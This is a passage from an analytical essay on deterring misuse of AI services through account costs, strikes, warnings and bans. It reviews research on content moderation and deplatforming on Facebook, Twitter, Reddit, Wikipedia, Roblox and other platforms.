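A deposit that users lose if they break the rules would be fairer to honest people than a fee, because they would eventually get their money back. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees because a deposit requires a central authority to judge behaviour, and many people on the internet distrusted such authorities. An AI developer already judges behaviour on its own service, so this objection is weaker there. Users might still hesitate to leave a deposit with a company whose filters sometimes flag innocent requests.

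Their last option is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for a particular service, and with the right encryption it doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly blame failures of accountability on disposable identities rather than on anonymity. To enforce a ban, a developer must be able to recognize a returning user, but it doesn't need to know the user's real name.

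### The price of a violation

The developer of an AI service punishes misuse itself, so it doesn't need other users to cooperate. But cheap accounts still limit what its penalties can achieve, and that limit can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the developer detects each violation with probability *p*, independently of the others. It issues warnings at first and bans the account at the *k*-th detection. If it detects one violation in ten, a user will commit ten violations per detection on average. The average number of violations per account is therefore *k*/*p*. If a replacement account costs *c*, the average account cost per violation is *cp*/*k*.

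The prices and detection rates in this table are illustrative, not estimates for any real AI service.

| Cost of a new account | Share of violations detected | Detections before a ban | Average violations per account | Account cost per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 10% | 3 | 30 | 0.9 cents |
| $0.26 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 2.6 cents |
| $50 | 10% | 3 | 30 | $1.67 |
| $50 | 10% | 1 | 10 | $5.00 |

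The last column is the expected loss in Becker's formula, assuming the account is all the violator has to lose. With 26-cent accounts, a three-strike ban deters only people who value a violation at less than about a cent. Moving to one strike raises the expected loss to 2.6 cents, still far too little to deter someone whose phishing emails are worth $2 each. With $50 accounts, the same move raises the expected loss per email from $1.67 to $5, so the phisher would stop only under the one-strike rule.

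The number of strikes therefore matters only for people whose benefit from a violation lies between the two costs. When accounts cost 26 cents, these are people who value a violation at between 0.9 and 2.6 cents, and there can't be many of them. A stricter rule would also ban more people whom the filters had flagged by mistake.

The developer can raise the cost of a violation more by making new accounts expensive than by dropping warnings or catching more violations. Dropping two warnings triples the cost. Catching every violation instead of one in ten would multiply it by ten, which is the most that better detection could do. Raising the price of a new account from 26 cents to $50 multiplies it by 192.

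Averages can obscure how little escalating penalties do to stop people who need only a few answers. If a developer detects 10% of violations, someone who makes five forbidden requests and then stops has a 41% chance of being banned under a one-strike rule, but less than a 1% chance under a three-strike rule. Three strikes may be reasonable for spam, where the fiftieth message does about as much harm as the first, but they offer little protection when a handful of answers could do serious damage. Developers therefore have good reason to skip warnings for the gravest offences, as OpenAI does when it confirms that someone is using ChatGPT to plan violence.

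The formula also assumes that violators get what they asked for even when the developer catches them. That is realistic if the developer finds violations by reviewing logs. If it blocks each violation it detects, violators get fewer useful answers from each account. The difference is small when detection is poor but large when detection is good. Suppose accounts cost 26 cents and the developer detects 90% of violations, banning an account the first time it detects one. A violation costs about 23 cents if the developer detects violations only afterwards. If the developer blocks the requests it detects, the violator loses nine accounts on average for each successful answer, at a cost of $2.34.

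### What else a banned user loses

Replacing an account takes time as well as money. If setting up a new account takes 15 minutes and the violator values their time at $20 an hour, the replacement cost rises from $0.26 to $5.26, and the cost per violation under the three-strike rule rises from 0.9 cents to about 18 cents. For an individual, the delay may matter much more than the price. A reseller who opens hundreds of accounts can automate the setup, which brings the time per account close to zero.

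Banned users may also lose saved conversations, unfinished work, the rest of a paid subscription or, with Google, their email. These losses can strongly deter misuse, but mostly among people who use one account for everything. Someone who plans to break the rules can keep their real work elsewhere and use a throwaway account. The heaviest losses then fall on people who broke a rule carelessly or on impulse, who were probably the easiest to stop.

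Opening a new account doesn't remove the fear of prosecution. Suppose a fraudster thinks each violation carries a one in 100,000 chance of conviction, and that a conviction would be as bad as losing $50,000. That adds 50 cents to the expected cost of every violation, more than 50 times the account cost in the cheapest case above. So a ban that costs almost nothing could still deter someone who thinks it means the developer knows who they are and might tell the police.

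It is hard to say how many people think this way. A fraudster in a country that rarely investigates online crime may believe the risk is zero. If Nagin is right about severity, threatening longer sentences would not help much, but convincing people that the developer can identify them might.

Penalties can also make matters worse. Braithwaite (2018) regards deterrence as a weak strategy, best tried after others have failed, and warns that punishment or the threat of it sometimes provokes defiance. For example, a curious tester who sees a ban as a challenge might open a new account they would not otherwise have wanted.

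### What a warning gives away

In the formula, every violation is equally likely to be caught, but a warning may make later violations harder to catch. Although a careless user may learn the rule from it, a deliberate violator finds out which request the developer noticed and can then change the wording, slow down or split the task into innocent-looking parts.

If the three-strike rule again starts with 10% of violations detected, and the first warning teaches the violator enough to halve that rate to 5%, they will commit an average of 10 violations up to the first detection and 20 more up to each of the next two, for a total of 50 per account instead of 30. Telling users exactly which request broke the rules would help careless users most, but it would also help deliberate violators avoid the filters.

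A developer can offset this by watching an account more closely after the first strike. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly recommend more frequent inspections, as well as heavier penalties, for firms that keep refusing to comply. If closer checks then raised the detection rate from 10% to 50%, the violator would average 10 violations up to the first detection and 2 up to each of the next two. That makes 14 in total, only four more than under an immediate ban, and careless users would still get a chance to stop. A violator who returned under a new name would face the 10% detection rate again, unless the developer recognised them.

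## Do warnings and temporary penalties reduce repeat violations on social platforms?

Warnings and short suspensions seem to reduce repeat violations on social platforms. In a study of Facebook, deleting a comment and warning its author roughly halved the author's violations over the next week. In an experiment on Twitter, warning users about suspension cut their hateful language by about 10% for a week. Effects beyond a month are much less certain, and both studies could measure only people who kept using the same account.

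### Deletion and a warning on Facebook

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West analysed 412 million public Facebook comments written by 1.3 million US adults between June and August 2022. A classifier scored how likely each comment was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so other people could see them only by choosing to display all comments. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author.

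The researchers compared comments just above the threshold with comments just below it. Comparing everyone whose comments were deleted with everybody else would be misleading, because people who write the worst comments probably go on to break more rules. If the threshold were 0.90, a comment scoring 0.901 would be practically the same as one scoring 0.899, but Facebook would be much more likely to delete the first. If the two groups of commenters then behave differently, the deletion and warning are the likely reason. This method is called regression discontinuity, after the jump in outcomes that researchers look for at the threshold.

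Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold, for example because users had reported them, and left up some above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later violations at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. As an invented example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion would have prevented about 0.12 violations.

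First-time offenders, who received only a warning, also had an average of about 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted by Facebook over the next seven days than authors just below the threshold. Those authors averaged 0.23, so the warning and deletion prevented about half of the violations that Facebook would otherwise have caught. The warned authors also wrote 4.6 fewer comments that week than the roughly 13 written by authors just below the threshold. By four weeks, the researchers could still detect a difference in violations, but no longer in how much people commented.

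The effect on violations probably weakened over time, though. Deletion prevented 0.19 violations per first-time offender over four weeks, 0.12 of them in the first week. The margins of error are wide, but there is no sign that people compensated by breaking more rules later.

Repeat offenders also lost their posting rights for 24 hours. The researchers started counting violations after the suspension ended, so that they wouldn't mistake being unable to post for being deterred. These users had 0.11 fewer violations over seven days and 0.28 fewer over four weeks. The suspension may not explain why the four-week figure is larger than the one for first-time offenders, because the margins of error overlap heavily and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

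The method measures the effect of deletion only for comments near the deletion threshold. Someone whose comment barely qualified for deletion may respond to a warning better than someone who posted an obvious death threat. The researchers also counted only the violations that Facebook acted on, so anyone who had learned to evade the classifier would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

### Does the offender have to notice?

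Hiding comments on Facebook had no detectable effect on the commenters' later behavior. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, suggest this is because Facebook notified people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them.

They also ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 members in each. The first began in August 2022. For half the members, Nextdoor hid comments that somebody had reported and a model rated as likely to break the rules. Many people had already seen these comments by the time Nextdoor hid them, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. The second trial began in November 2023. It used a classifier to score posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

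Members with the filter didn't write fewer offensive posts or comments than the others in either trial. They also visited the site and posted about as much as before. The researchers compared the 30 days before and after the filter began in the first trial, and the 60 days before and after in the second.

Together with the Facebook study, this suggests that a penalty deters people only if they notice it. That also makes sense in theory, because people can't weigh a penalty they don't know about. Hiding a comment might still have discouraged its author by reducing the replies it got, but neither study gives evidence of this.

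The evidence falls short of proof. Facebook notified users when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them. However, deletion also removed the comment completely, counted towards a suspension and applied to comments with higher scores. Facebook had no group of users whose comments it deleted without notice, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the notice.

The Nextdoor trials randomised who saw the filtered feed rather than whose posts the filter caught. The filter hid offensive posts only from members assigned to the filtered feed, whichever group the post's author was in. The trials therefore show that seeing less offensive content didn't make people produce less of it. They provide little evidence about how people respond when a platform secretly hides their posts.

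There were also very few offenders to study. In the second trial, members wrote about 0.002 offensive comments each in the 60 days after the filter began, or roughly 100 per group of 50,000 people. With so few comments, a fall of a quarter could easily have gone undetected.

A cleaner experiment would delete every comment above the threshold but notify only a randomly chosen half of the commenters. AI developers could run a similar test on minor violations.

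### Threats and reminders on Twitter

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people behave better after learning that someone they follow has lost their account. In the summer of 2020, the researchers tracked 5,754 new Twitter accounts that had used hateful language, and Twitter suspended 59 of them within two weeks. From the followers of 27 suspended accounts, the researchers then selected 4,327 who had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own recent tweets.

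The researchers randomly assigned each follower to receive one of six warnings or none. The warnings were public tweets saying that the suspended account was gone and that the recipient could be next. The researchers sent them from accounts they had set up, with about 100 followers each, not from Twitter itself.

Over the next week, the warnings lowered the hateful share of people's tweets by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 7%. The researchers found no effect over a month. They measured hateful language with a list of words, so a user who switched to an unlisted insult would have counted as improved.

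Some warnings stressed the cost of losing an account, while others were worded to make the threat more credible or the sender seem more legitimate. The differences in effect were too small to be sure of, but the cost warnings seemed to have the least effect, and neither of the two had a clear effect by itself. If people were mainly afraid of losing their accounts, a reminder of what they would lose should have helped. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language.

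Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a reminder that carried no threat. For six weeks in early 2021, Twitter ran an experiment with 219,052 users who were about to send a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. Half saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply first. They could edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

People sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Of 100 revisions the researchers checked, 37 were less offensive than the original, but 18 merely disguised a swear word with asterisks or similar tricks. Users who saw the prompts still sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies during the experiment, and they didn't send significantly fewer replies in total. Each time users saw a prompt, they became more likely to send their reply unchanged.

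This 6% isn't comparable with the 10% in the suspension experiment, because the users, measures and periods all differed. But the prompts show that an interruption can reduce violations without a penalty, so part of the apparent deterrent effect of warnings may come from users pausing to think. An AI developer could get that part of the benefit by asking users to reconsider a request, without recording a strike.

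### What removal changed on Reddit

Srinivasan and colleagues used the ChangeMyView moderators' delays, described earlier, to isolate the effect of removing a comment. They found that removal had an effect, although their study is sometimes read as showing none.

After moderators removed a comment, the user's next comment was less likely to break the rules than their last one before the removal. A control group of similar users, whose comments moderators removed slightly later, showed no such drop at the same point. The researchers found this in 775 matched cases where users were posting in other discussions, and again in 1,139 where they were still posting in the original one.

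Removal made users more likely to follow the rules, but there was no good evidence that it made them more polite or more persuasive. In a simple before-and-after comparison, people swore less after a removal and wrote comments that other users rated more highly. These improvements didn't hold up when the researchers used the delay to test for cause and effect, and they may have come from people leaving a heated argument.

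The causal finding covers only the next comment, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted a week. It also covers only first and second removals. A third removal within six months led to a temporary ban, so many of these users may have known that a heavier penalty was coming. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had switched to a new account.

### Do longer suspensions work better?

Wikipedia's moderators can temporarily block editors from making changes. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 editors for six months after their first block. The blocks were for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit wars, in which people repeatedly undo each other's changes. All had been active for at least a month before the block and had written at least eight comments.

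Moderators blocked 38.5% of these editors again within six months, and 15.4% within a week. The paper's introduction gives a six-month figure of 18% for "established members", but the researchers don't define that group or explain the difference. The 38.5% figure is safer to use because it covers everyone in the sample.

Within six months, 30% of the blocked editors had stopped taking part in Wikipedia's discussions, a third of them during the block itself. Editors who have left can't be blocked again, so departures make the repeat rate look lower. If none of those who left had already received a second block, then the 38.5% of editors who were blocked again all came from the 70% who stayed, and the repeat rate among those who stayed was 55%.

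The researchers compared editors blocked for up to a day with those blocked for longer and found no significant difference in how many were blocked again. Within a month, 30% of those with longer blocks had left, compared with 24% of those with shorter ones.

Longer blocks appeared to drive people away without improving anybody's behaviour. But moderators chose the length, and they probably gave longer blocks to worse offenders, who might normally reoffend more often than mild ones. Long blocks could have reduced serious offenders' reoffending to the same rate as mild offenders', and the figures would still show no difference.

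Roblox, an online gaming platform, avoided this problem by assigning suspension lengths experimentally. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two experiments, with 511,304 and 262,745 users. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, the first compared one-hour and one-day suspensions for a first violation, and the second compared one-day and three-day suspensions for a second violation. The players were at least 13 and had broken rules on harassment, bullying or scams.

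In both experiments, players given the longer suspension were less likely to reoffend and received fewer further penalties, and other players reported them less often. Longer suspensions didn't drive players away, in contrast to the pattern on Wikipedia. The longer suspensions worked better for first-time violators, which suggests that a platform shouldn't make its first penalty too light.

This is better evidence about length than the Wikipedia study, but it doesn't mean that even longer suspensions would work better still. A player who logs off for the night may never notice a one-hour suspension, so a one-day suspension may work better mainly because more players notice it. Nagin's finding that longer prison sentences add little deterrence concerns penalties that nobody could overlook.

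Part of the improvement could also be incapacitation, since a player suspended for a day has 23 fewer hours in which to offend than one suspended for an hour, unless the count of offenses starts when each suspension ends. And because every player in the experiments was suspended, the results show which length works better, but not how much better either is than a warning.

Other evidence about suspensions is less encouraging. *I'll be back* (2021) compared tweets from suspended Twitter accounts before the suspension and after Twitter restored them. Levels of disgust and overall tone were similar in both periods. These are indirect measures of rule-breaking, since people can express disgust without violating any policy. Twitter may also have restored some accounts because it had suspended them by mistake, in which case their owners had no rule-breaking to correct.

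When a penalty reduces bad behaviour on a platform, some of the reduction may come from people leaving. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (2025), published by Activision's research group, found that moderation both reduced disruptive behaviour and discouraged disruptive players from taking part. A game company may be happy with either result, but a user who leaves an AI developer's service after a suspension may be asking another company's model for the same thing.

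### Whether people think the penalty is fair

Wikipedia lets blocked editors argue with the moderators, and their messages give some idea of how they see the penalty. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that editors who apologised were less likely to be blocked again, while those who challenged the moderators with blunt questions were somewhat more likely to be. Editors who used words such as "unfair" and "unjust" also seemed more likely to be blocked again, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

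Moderators shortened the block for 15% of the editors. These editors were significantly less likely to reoffend, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Since the length of a block seemed to make no difference, the researchers suggest that a successful appeal reduces reoffending by convincing people that the system is fair.

That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that editors whose blocks were shortened were probably already less likely to reoffend. Wikipedia's moderators usually shorten a block when the editor admits fault and convincingly promises to stop. The researchers found much the same pattern when they compared editors with similar experience and activity, but those controls can't account for whether an editor is sorry. They describe their findings as correlations.

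In *Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (2026), players judged six explanations of an automated temporary ban. Evidence of the offence was essential to whether they thought the ban was fair. The study measured opinions, not later behaviour. Katsaros and colleagues cite evidence on later behaviour from Reddit, where Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that users were less likely to have later posts removed if they received an explanation for the first removal.

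If these findings carry over to AI, vague warnings like the ones OpenAI's users complained about are less effective than they could be with people who are willing to comply.

People don't seem to mind if the warning comes from a machine. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) found higher compliance among Reddit users after a removal when the notice came from a bot than when it came from a human moderator's personal account or the moderation team's shared account. Users notified by a bot were also less likely to censor themselves afterwards. The study attributes this to bots seeming impersonal and less judgmental, which makes people feel less need to push back. This is useful for AI developers, which would struggle to write to every violator by hand.

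Among Reddit users who committed the most serious violations, moderation could reduce posting, but better-worded notices didn't get them to follow the rules. *Who, Why, and How* recommends that platforms rely on account penalties and graduated enforcement for these users.

### What strike statistics cannot prove

Platforms often defend their strike systems by citing how few people reoffend. As noted earlier, Meta claimed that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes didn't break the rules again within 60 days. Such a number means little without a comparison group like the one in the Twitter prompt experiment, where half of the users never saw a prompt.

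| Offensive replies written during the experiment | Users who never saw prompts | Users who saw prompts | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 37.9% | 36.3% | −4.3% |
| At least 3 | 20.1% | 18.4% | −8.3% |
| At least 4 | 12.7% | 11.2% | −11.5% |
| At least 5 | 8.6% | 7.5% | −12.9% |

In the Twitter experiment, 64% of users who saw a prompt never wrote a second offensive reply, compared with 62% of users who never saw one, so the prompt made a difference of less than two percentage points. Without that comparison, most readers would have taken the 64% figure as a sign that prompts work well.

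The Facebook study gives a similar benchmark for Meta. Users whose comments fell just short of the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 further violations in the next week, so at least 77% of them had none, even though Facebook would normally have hidden their comments without a warning. This shows that most people stop for a while without a formal penalty. We can't infer from it what the 60-day rate would have been without strikes, because people have more time to reoffend in 60 days than in seven.

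One moderation practitioner quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) agreed that most people who break the rules aren't repeat offenders, and advised platforms not to assume bad intentions.

Repeat rates also leave out every violation the platform misses. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected public tweets from one day in September 2022 and had trained native speakers label 540,000 of them. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the people who wrote them.

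A platform can count only the repeat violations it catches. Suppose it catches one violation in five, and every user with a strike breaks the rules exactly once more. The platform would catch 20% of these users and could report that the other 80% never reoffended, although all of them did. If it cut its moderation staff and caught fewer violations, its published rate could improve without any change in users' behavior.

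People leaving the platform also distorts the rate, as it did on Wikipedia. Those who left might have started following the rules, or they might be posting the same things under another name.

Meta's strikes may still work. The Facebook study suggests that deletion and a warning reduce violations for at least a few weeks. But this evidence comes from comparing people on either side of a threshold, and the 80% figure adds almost nothing to it. Meta could publish such comparisons regularly, because its systems already sort comments by score. An AI developer whose classifier triggers warnings above a certain score could do the same.

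### From public posts to private chats

The Facebook result may carry over to AI services because the penalty didn't depend on public embarrassment. When Facebook deleted a comment, only its author received a warning, and other users saw no sign that the comment had existed. An AI developer's warning email is just as private, and there is no obvious reason why a careless user would take it less seriously.

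Other effects depend on an audience. In Facebook discussions with up to 20 comments, deleting one comment prevented about 0.9 later violations by other people in the same discussion. They hadn't received a warning, and probably behaved better because they had less to react to. A private conversation with a chatbot has no other participants to affect. The warnings about suspended accounts would also be hard to copy. Yildirim and colleagues point out that the recipients had chosen to follow the suspended Twitter users, and that news about a stranger might matter less. AI users generally don't know who else has received a ban.

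The violations differ too. Katsaros and colleagues designed their prompt for people who write something in anger and might soon regret it. Some AI misuse is similar, such as asking for an insulting message after an argument. A phishing campaign takes planning, so the phisher has had time to reconsider.

The biggest difference may be who the researchers studied. Facebook users would lose touch with friends if they gave up their accounts, and Wikipedia's editors had spent at least a month building a reputation. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil excluded accounts that existed only to cause disruption, because their owners have no reason to reform once caught. An account opened solely to write phishing emails is much more like the excluded accounts than the 6,026 in the study.

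## What happens after social platforms ban users or communities for good?

After a permanent ban, the people who remain on a social platform seem to behave slightly better on average, although a minority get worse. People who move to other sites usually reach far fewer readers, and some become more extreme. Neither result measures how much harm remains overall, which also depends on how much of the abuse continues elsewhere.

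Much of the research is about bans on communities rather than on individual accounts. When Reddit bans a subreddit (a forum), its members lose that forum but keep their accounts and can post in other subreddits. A ban from an AI service is harsher because the person loses the account.

### People who stay

In 2015 Reddit banned five subreddits for breaking its harassment rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two hate communities that Reddit closed that year and found that members who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech afterwards. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues report in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) that some members tried to start replacement subreddits, but without much success.

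Reddit banned nearly 2,000 more subreddits in June 2020 for promoting hate. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed almost 17,000 regular members of 15 of the most popular banned subreddits. They collected 16 million comments from the seven months before and after the ban and used a classifier to score each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. To make the two periods comparable, they looked at what members wrote on Reddit outside the banned subreddits.

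After the ban, 15.6% of the members never commented again during the seven months. The rest became 6.6% less toxic on average. In 14 of the 15 subreddits, the people who left had been more toxic than the people who stayed. The 6.6% fall is measured against the remaining members' own earlier comments, so the departures don't explain it.

The study had no comparison group. A follow-up, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), added one made up of about 17,000 users from three large subreddits that Reddit hadn't banned. Only about 2% of these users left over the same period, so the ban probably caused most of the departures. With the comparison group included, the estimated fall in toxicity shrank to 4.1%.

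Accounting for the comparison group changes the activity results even more. Members of the banned subreddits wrote 32% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, but comparison users also wrote 28% fewer. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the decline in both groups.

### The minority who get worse

About 5% of the members became much more toxic after the 2020 ban, with toxicity scores that rose by more than 0.1. The researchers describe this as a rise of more than 70% from these members' earlier level, but the percentage is relative to the group's typical score of 0.137. For a member who had already scored 0.4, a rise of 0.1 would be only 25%.

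A group of this size can easily go unnoticed in an average. Imagine 1,000 members who all start with a score of 0.137. If 50 of them rise by 0.15 and the other 950 fall by a little over 0.017, the average drops by 6.6%, the same as if all 1,000 had fallen by about 0.009. A moderator would much prefer the second outcome, because 50 very angry people can commit a lot of harassment.

Some of these increases could be due to chance, since the average score of someone who writes only a few comments can vary widely. But Cima and colleagues found far fewer extreme changes among the comparison users, and their main results held when they included only people who commented steadily in both periods. The backlash therefore seems real, and it resembles the defiance that Braithwaite warned punishment can provoke.

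Most of the angriest members didn't post more. Of the members who remained, 16% became more toxic and more active, while 38% became less toxic and less active.

### People who move

After Reddit penalised r/The_Donald and r/Incels, both communities moved to their own websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after. They fitted trend lines to the daily figures, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move because so many people were signing up at once. The table gives the levels estimated from these lines for the day of the move.

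| Daily level | r/The_Donald on Reddit | Its new site | r/Incels on Reddit | Its new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,650 | 12,234 | 4,840 | 2,189 |
| Active users | 7,593 | 2,819 | 960 | 183 |
| Newcomers | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |

Both communities lost more than half their posts and an even larger share of their active users. The collapse in newcomers to the Incels site may matter most in the long run. People browsing Reddit could come across r/Incels by chance, but they had to look for a separate website.

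The people who moved posted more per head than the average member had on Reddit, but the ban doesn't seem to have made them more active. The researchers found that people with the same username on both sites had been unusually active on Reddit to begin with, and typically posted less after moving, by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels. The most active quarter of these users dropped to about 25% of their earlier posting, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show that moving calms the most committed members in particular.

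More worryingly, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32% among the matched members of r/The_Donald who had written toxic posts both before and after the move. The researchers found no clear change among the Incels.

Total abuse can fall even if a community's posts become more toxic, as long as it posts much less. After r/The_Donald moved, its number of posts fell by 54%, while the toxic share of posts mentioning the community's favourite targets, such as "leftists", rose by 42%. If the toxic share of all its posts rose by the same proportion, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about a third. But post counts don't show whether a small, isolated group has become more dangerous, and the researchers say the link between such measures and real-world harm is still unclear.

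Ali, Saeed and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, studied people suspended from Twitter or Reddit who also had accounts on Gab, a social network with looser rules. They matched accounts by username and used a classifier to remove coincidental matches. On Gab, these people posted more each day than they had before. Those from Reddit became more toxic. Of those from Twitter, about 60% became slightly less toxic and 20% became much more toxic.

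The former Twitter users had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab, a drop of 98%. If someone posted twice as often on Gab, their posts would still have been read only about 4% as many times in total, assuming that the same share of followers read each post.

People became more active in Ali and colleagues' study and less active in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study. One reason could be that Ali and colleagues started from people who had posted on Gab and worked backwards, so they didn't count anyone who gave up social media after a suspension. They also relied on archived tweets, which may have missed some of people's earlier posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could see how many people didn't move to the new site, but couldn't tell whether they had gone somewhere else.

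### What escalating penalties did to communities

Reddit used escalating penalties against r/The_Donald. In June 2019 it quarantined the subreddit, hiding it from search results and showing visitors a warning page. A quarantine works as a warning to the whole community to reform. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most members from posting, and that June it banned the subreddit.

After Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald, its moderators set up a backup website and advertised it at the top of the subreddit, so members had somewhere to go when Reddit stopped them from posting. Reddit gave r/Incels only two weeks between quarantine and ban. That community also moved, but it lost a larger share of its active users than r/The_Donald did, and nearly all its newcomers. Two cases can't prove that the shorter notice caused the larger losses, since the communities differed in many other ways.

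Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that platforms act early, because a ban stops a community from growing and leaves fewer people to join its successor. This is a reason not to give organised groups a long series of warnings, but it doesn't apply to individuals who may have misunderstood a rule.

It isn't clear that the quarantine itself improved behaviour on r/The_Donald. According to Cima and colleagues, some researchers found that the community became less active and less toxic but more polarised, while others found no notable change in racist and misogynistic comments.

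*The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) presents newer data on 25 moderation actions on Reddit between 2015 and 2023. The dataset covers 339,000 users and nearly 39 million messages from the three months before and after each action. Comments and active users fell after nearly every action, whether it was a ban, a quarantine or the removal of posts. However, the dataset has no comparison groups and includes only people who had posted at least ten messages in the affected community during the three months before the action. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, as it did among the comparison users in 2020.

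The effects of bans differed between communities. After Reddit banned r/ChapoTrapHouse, a political forum, its members wrote about as many comments elsewhere on Reddit as before. After it banned r/DarkNetMarkets, a forum linked to illicit trade, 48% of the members who had also been posting elsewhere on Reddit stopped, and members' comments there fell by 86%. Members of r/GunsForSale, which Reddit banned on the same day, wrote 85% fewer comments elsewhere.

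People who came to Reddit to buy and sell may have had little reason to stay once they couldn't. They may also have abandoned their accounts out of caution and returned under new names. Many people who misuse AI also want a particular product, and if they go quiet after a penalty, that is only weak evidence that they no longer want it.

The dataset also covers some people who moved to Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Of the 4,550 active members of r/greatawakening, a banned conspiracy forum, 533 (12%) appeared on Voat under the same username. They wrote 71% fewer comments in the new community than in the old one. The 12% is a minimum, because others may have moved under a new name.

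### How much still reaches people

Some bans reduce harm by silencing people with large followings. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, examined three influencers whom Twitter had banned. Conversations about all three became less common, and their supporters became less active and less toxic overall. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that attention declined after both temporary and permanent bans, so a ban may not need to be permanent to have this effect.

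Facebook has tried removing the leaders of hate organisations all at once. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six of these operations, each of which removed several hundred core members. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which gave them data that outsiders can't get. They sampled 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with posts by the removed members. Because Facebook acted against the organisations at different times, the researchers could compare the audiences of organisations it had already acted against with the audiences of those it hadn't reached yet.

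Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts or other items a day. Afterwards they saw nearly 0.5 fewer, a fall of roughly 10%. They also saw less hateful content from other sources, so the loss of posts from the people Facebook had removed explains only part of the fall. On average they produced slightly less hateful content themselves, but they also posted less overall, and the hateful share of their comments didn't change.

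The organisations' closest followers at first saw and wrote more hateful content than before, but within two months they too had improved. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, found a similar pattern after Twitter's mass removals in January 2021. The news that ordinary users shared became more partisan at first, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Measuring only the first few weeks would have made both sets of removals look worse than they were.

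Thomas and Wahedi argue that removing leaders at the same time matters because it leaves nobody to help returning members find each other. Warning the leaders one at a time would give them a chance to regroup, although it might also provoke less anger. The researchers had no gradual removals for comparison.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter carried out a much larger removal, taking down 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues analysed a panel of more than 500,000 active users in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) and found that less misinformation circulated after the removals. People who had followed the removed accounts also tended to share less of it.

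A newer study, which covers escalating penalties, is less encouraging. In March 2021 Twitter introduced a "five strikes" policy for medical misinformation, with increasingly severe warnings that ended in a ban. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets about vaccines from 2020 to 2022. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics, who were likely targets of the policy, produced a smaller share of tweets than earlier trends predicted. But each of their tweets got 40% more retweets per follower than predicted, and the websites they linked to became less reliable.

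Other sceptical communities grew, and the sceptics' combined share of the vaccine tweets in the sample rose from about 25% before Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation to about 60% by the end of 2022. Broniatowski and colleagues think Twitter's design helps explain this, because anyone can retweet anyone, and neighbouring communities can easily pass on what a banned account would have posted. That would mean other users replaced the banned accounts, rather than the banned users moving elsewhere.

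The policy may not have caused the growth. Vaccines reached the public during the same period, which gave sceptics more to argue about. Supporters may also have lost interest once they were vaccinated, which could have raised the sceptics' share even if sceptics tweeted no more than before. The researchers avoid causal language. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the five-strike policy solved the problem. They also cover almost two years, whereas much of the more favourable evidence covers weeks or months.

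### When people only want the content

The clearest failure of deplatforming in this research appears in people's browsing rather than their posting. Parler, a fringe social network, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* used panels that recorded which sites 112,705 people visited, and compared changes in activity among 996 of them. Parler's users spent more time on other fringe networks, and their total activity on such networks didn't fall significantly.

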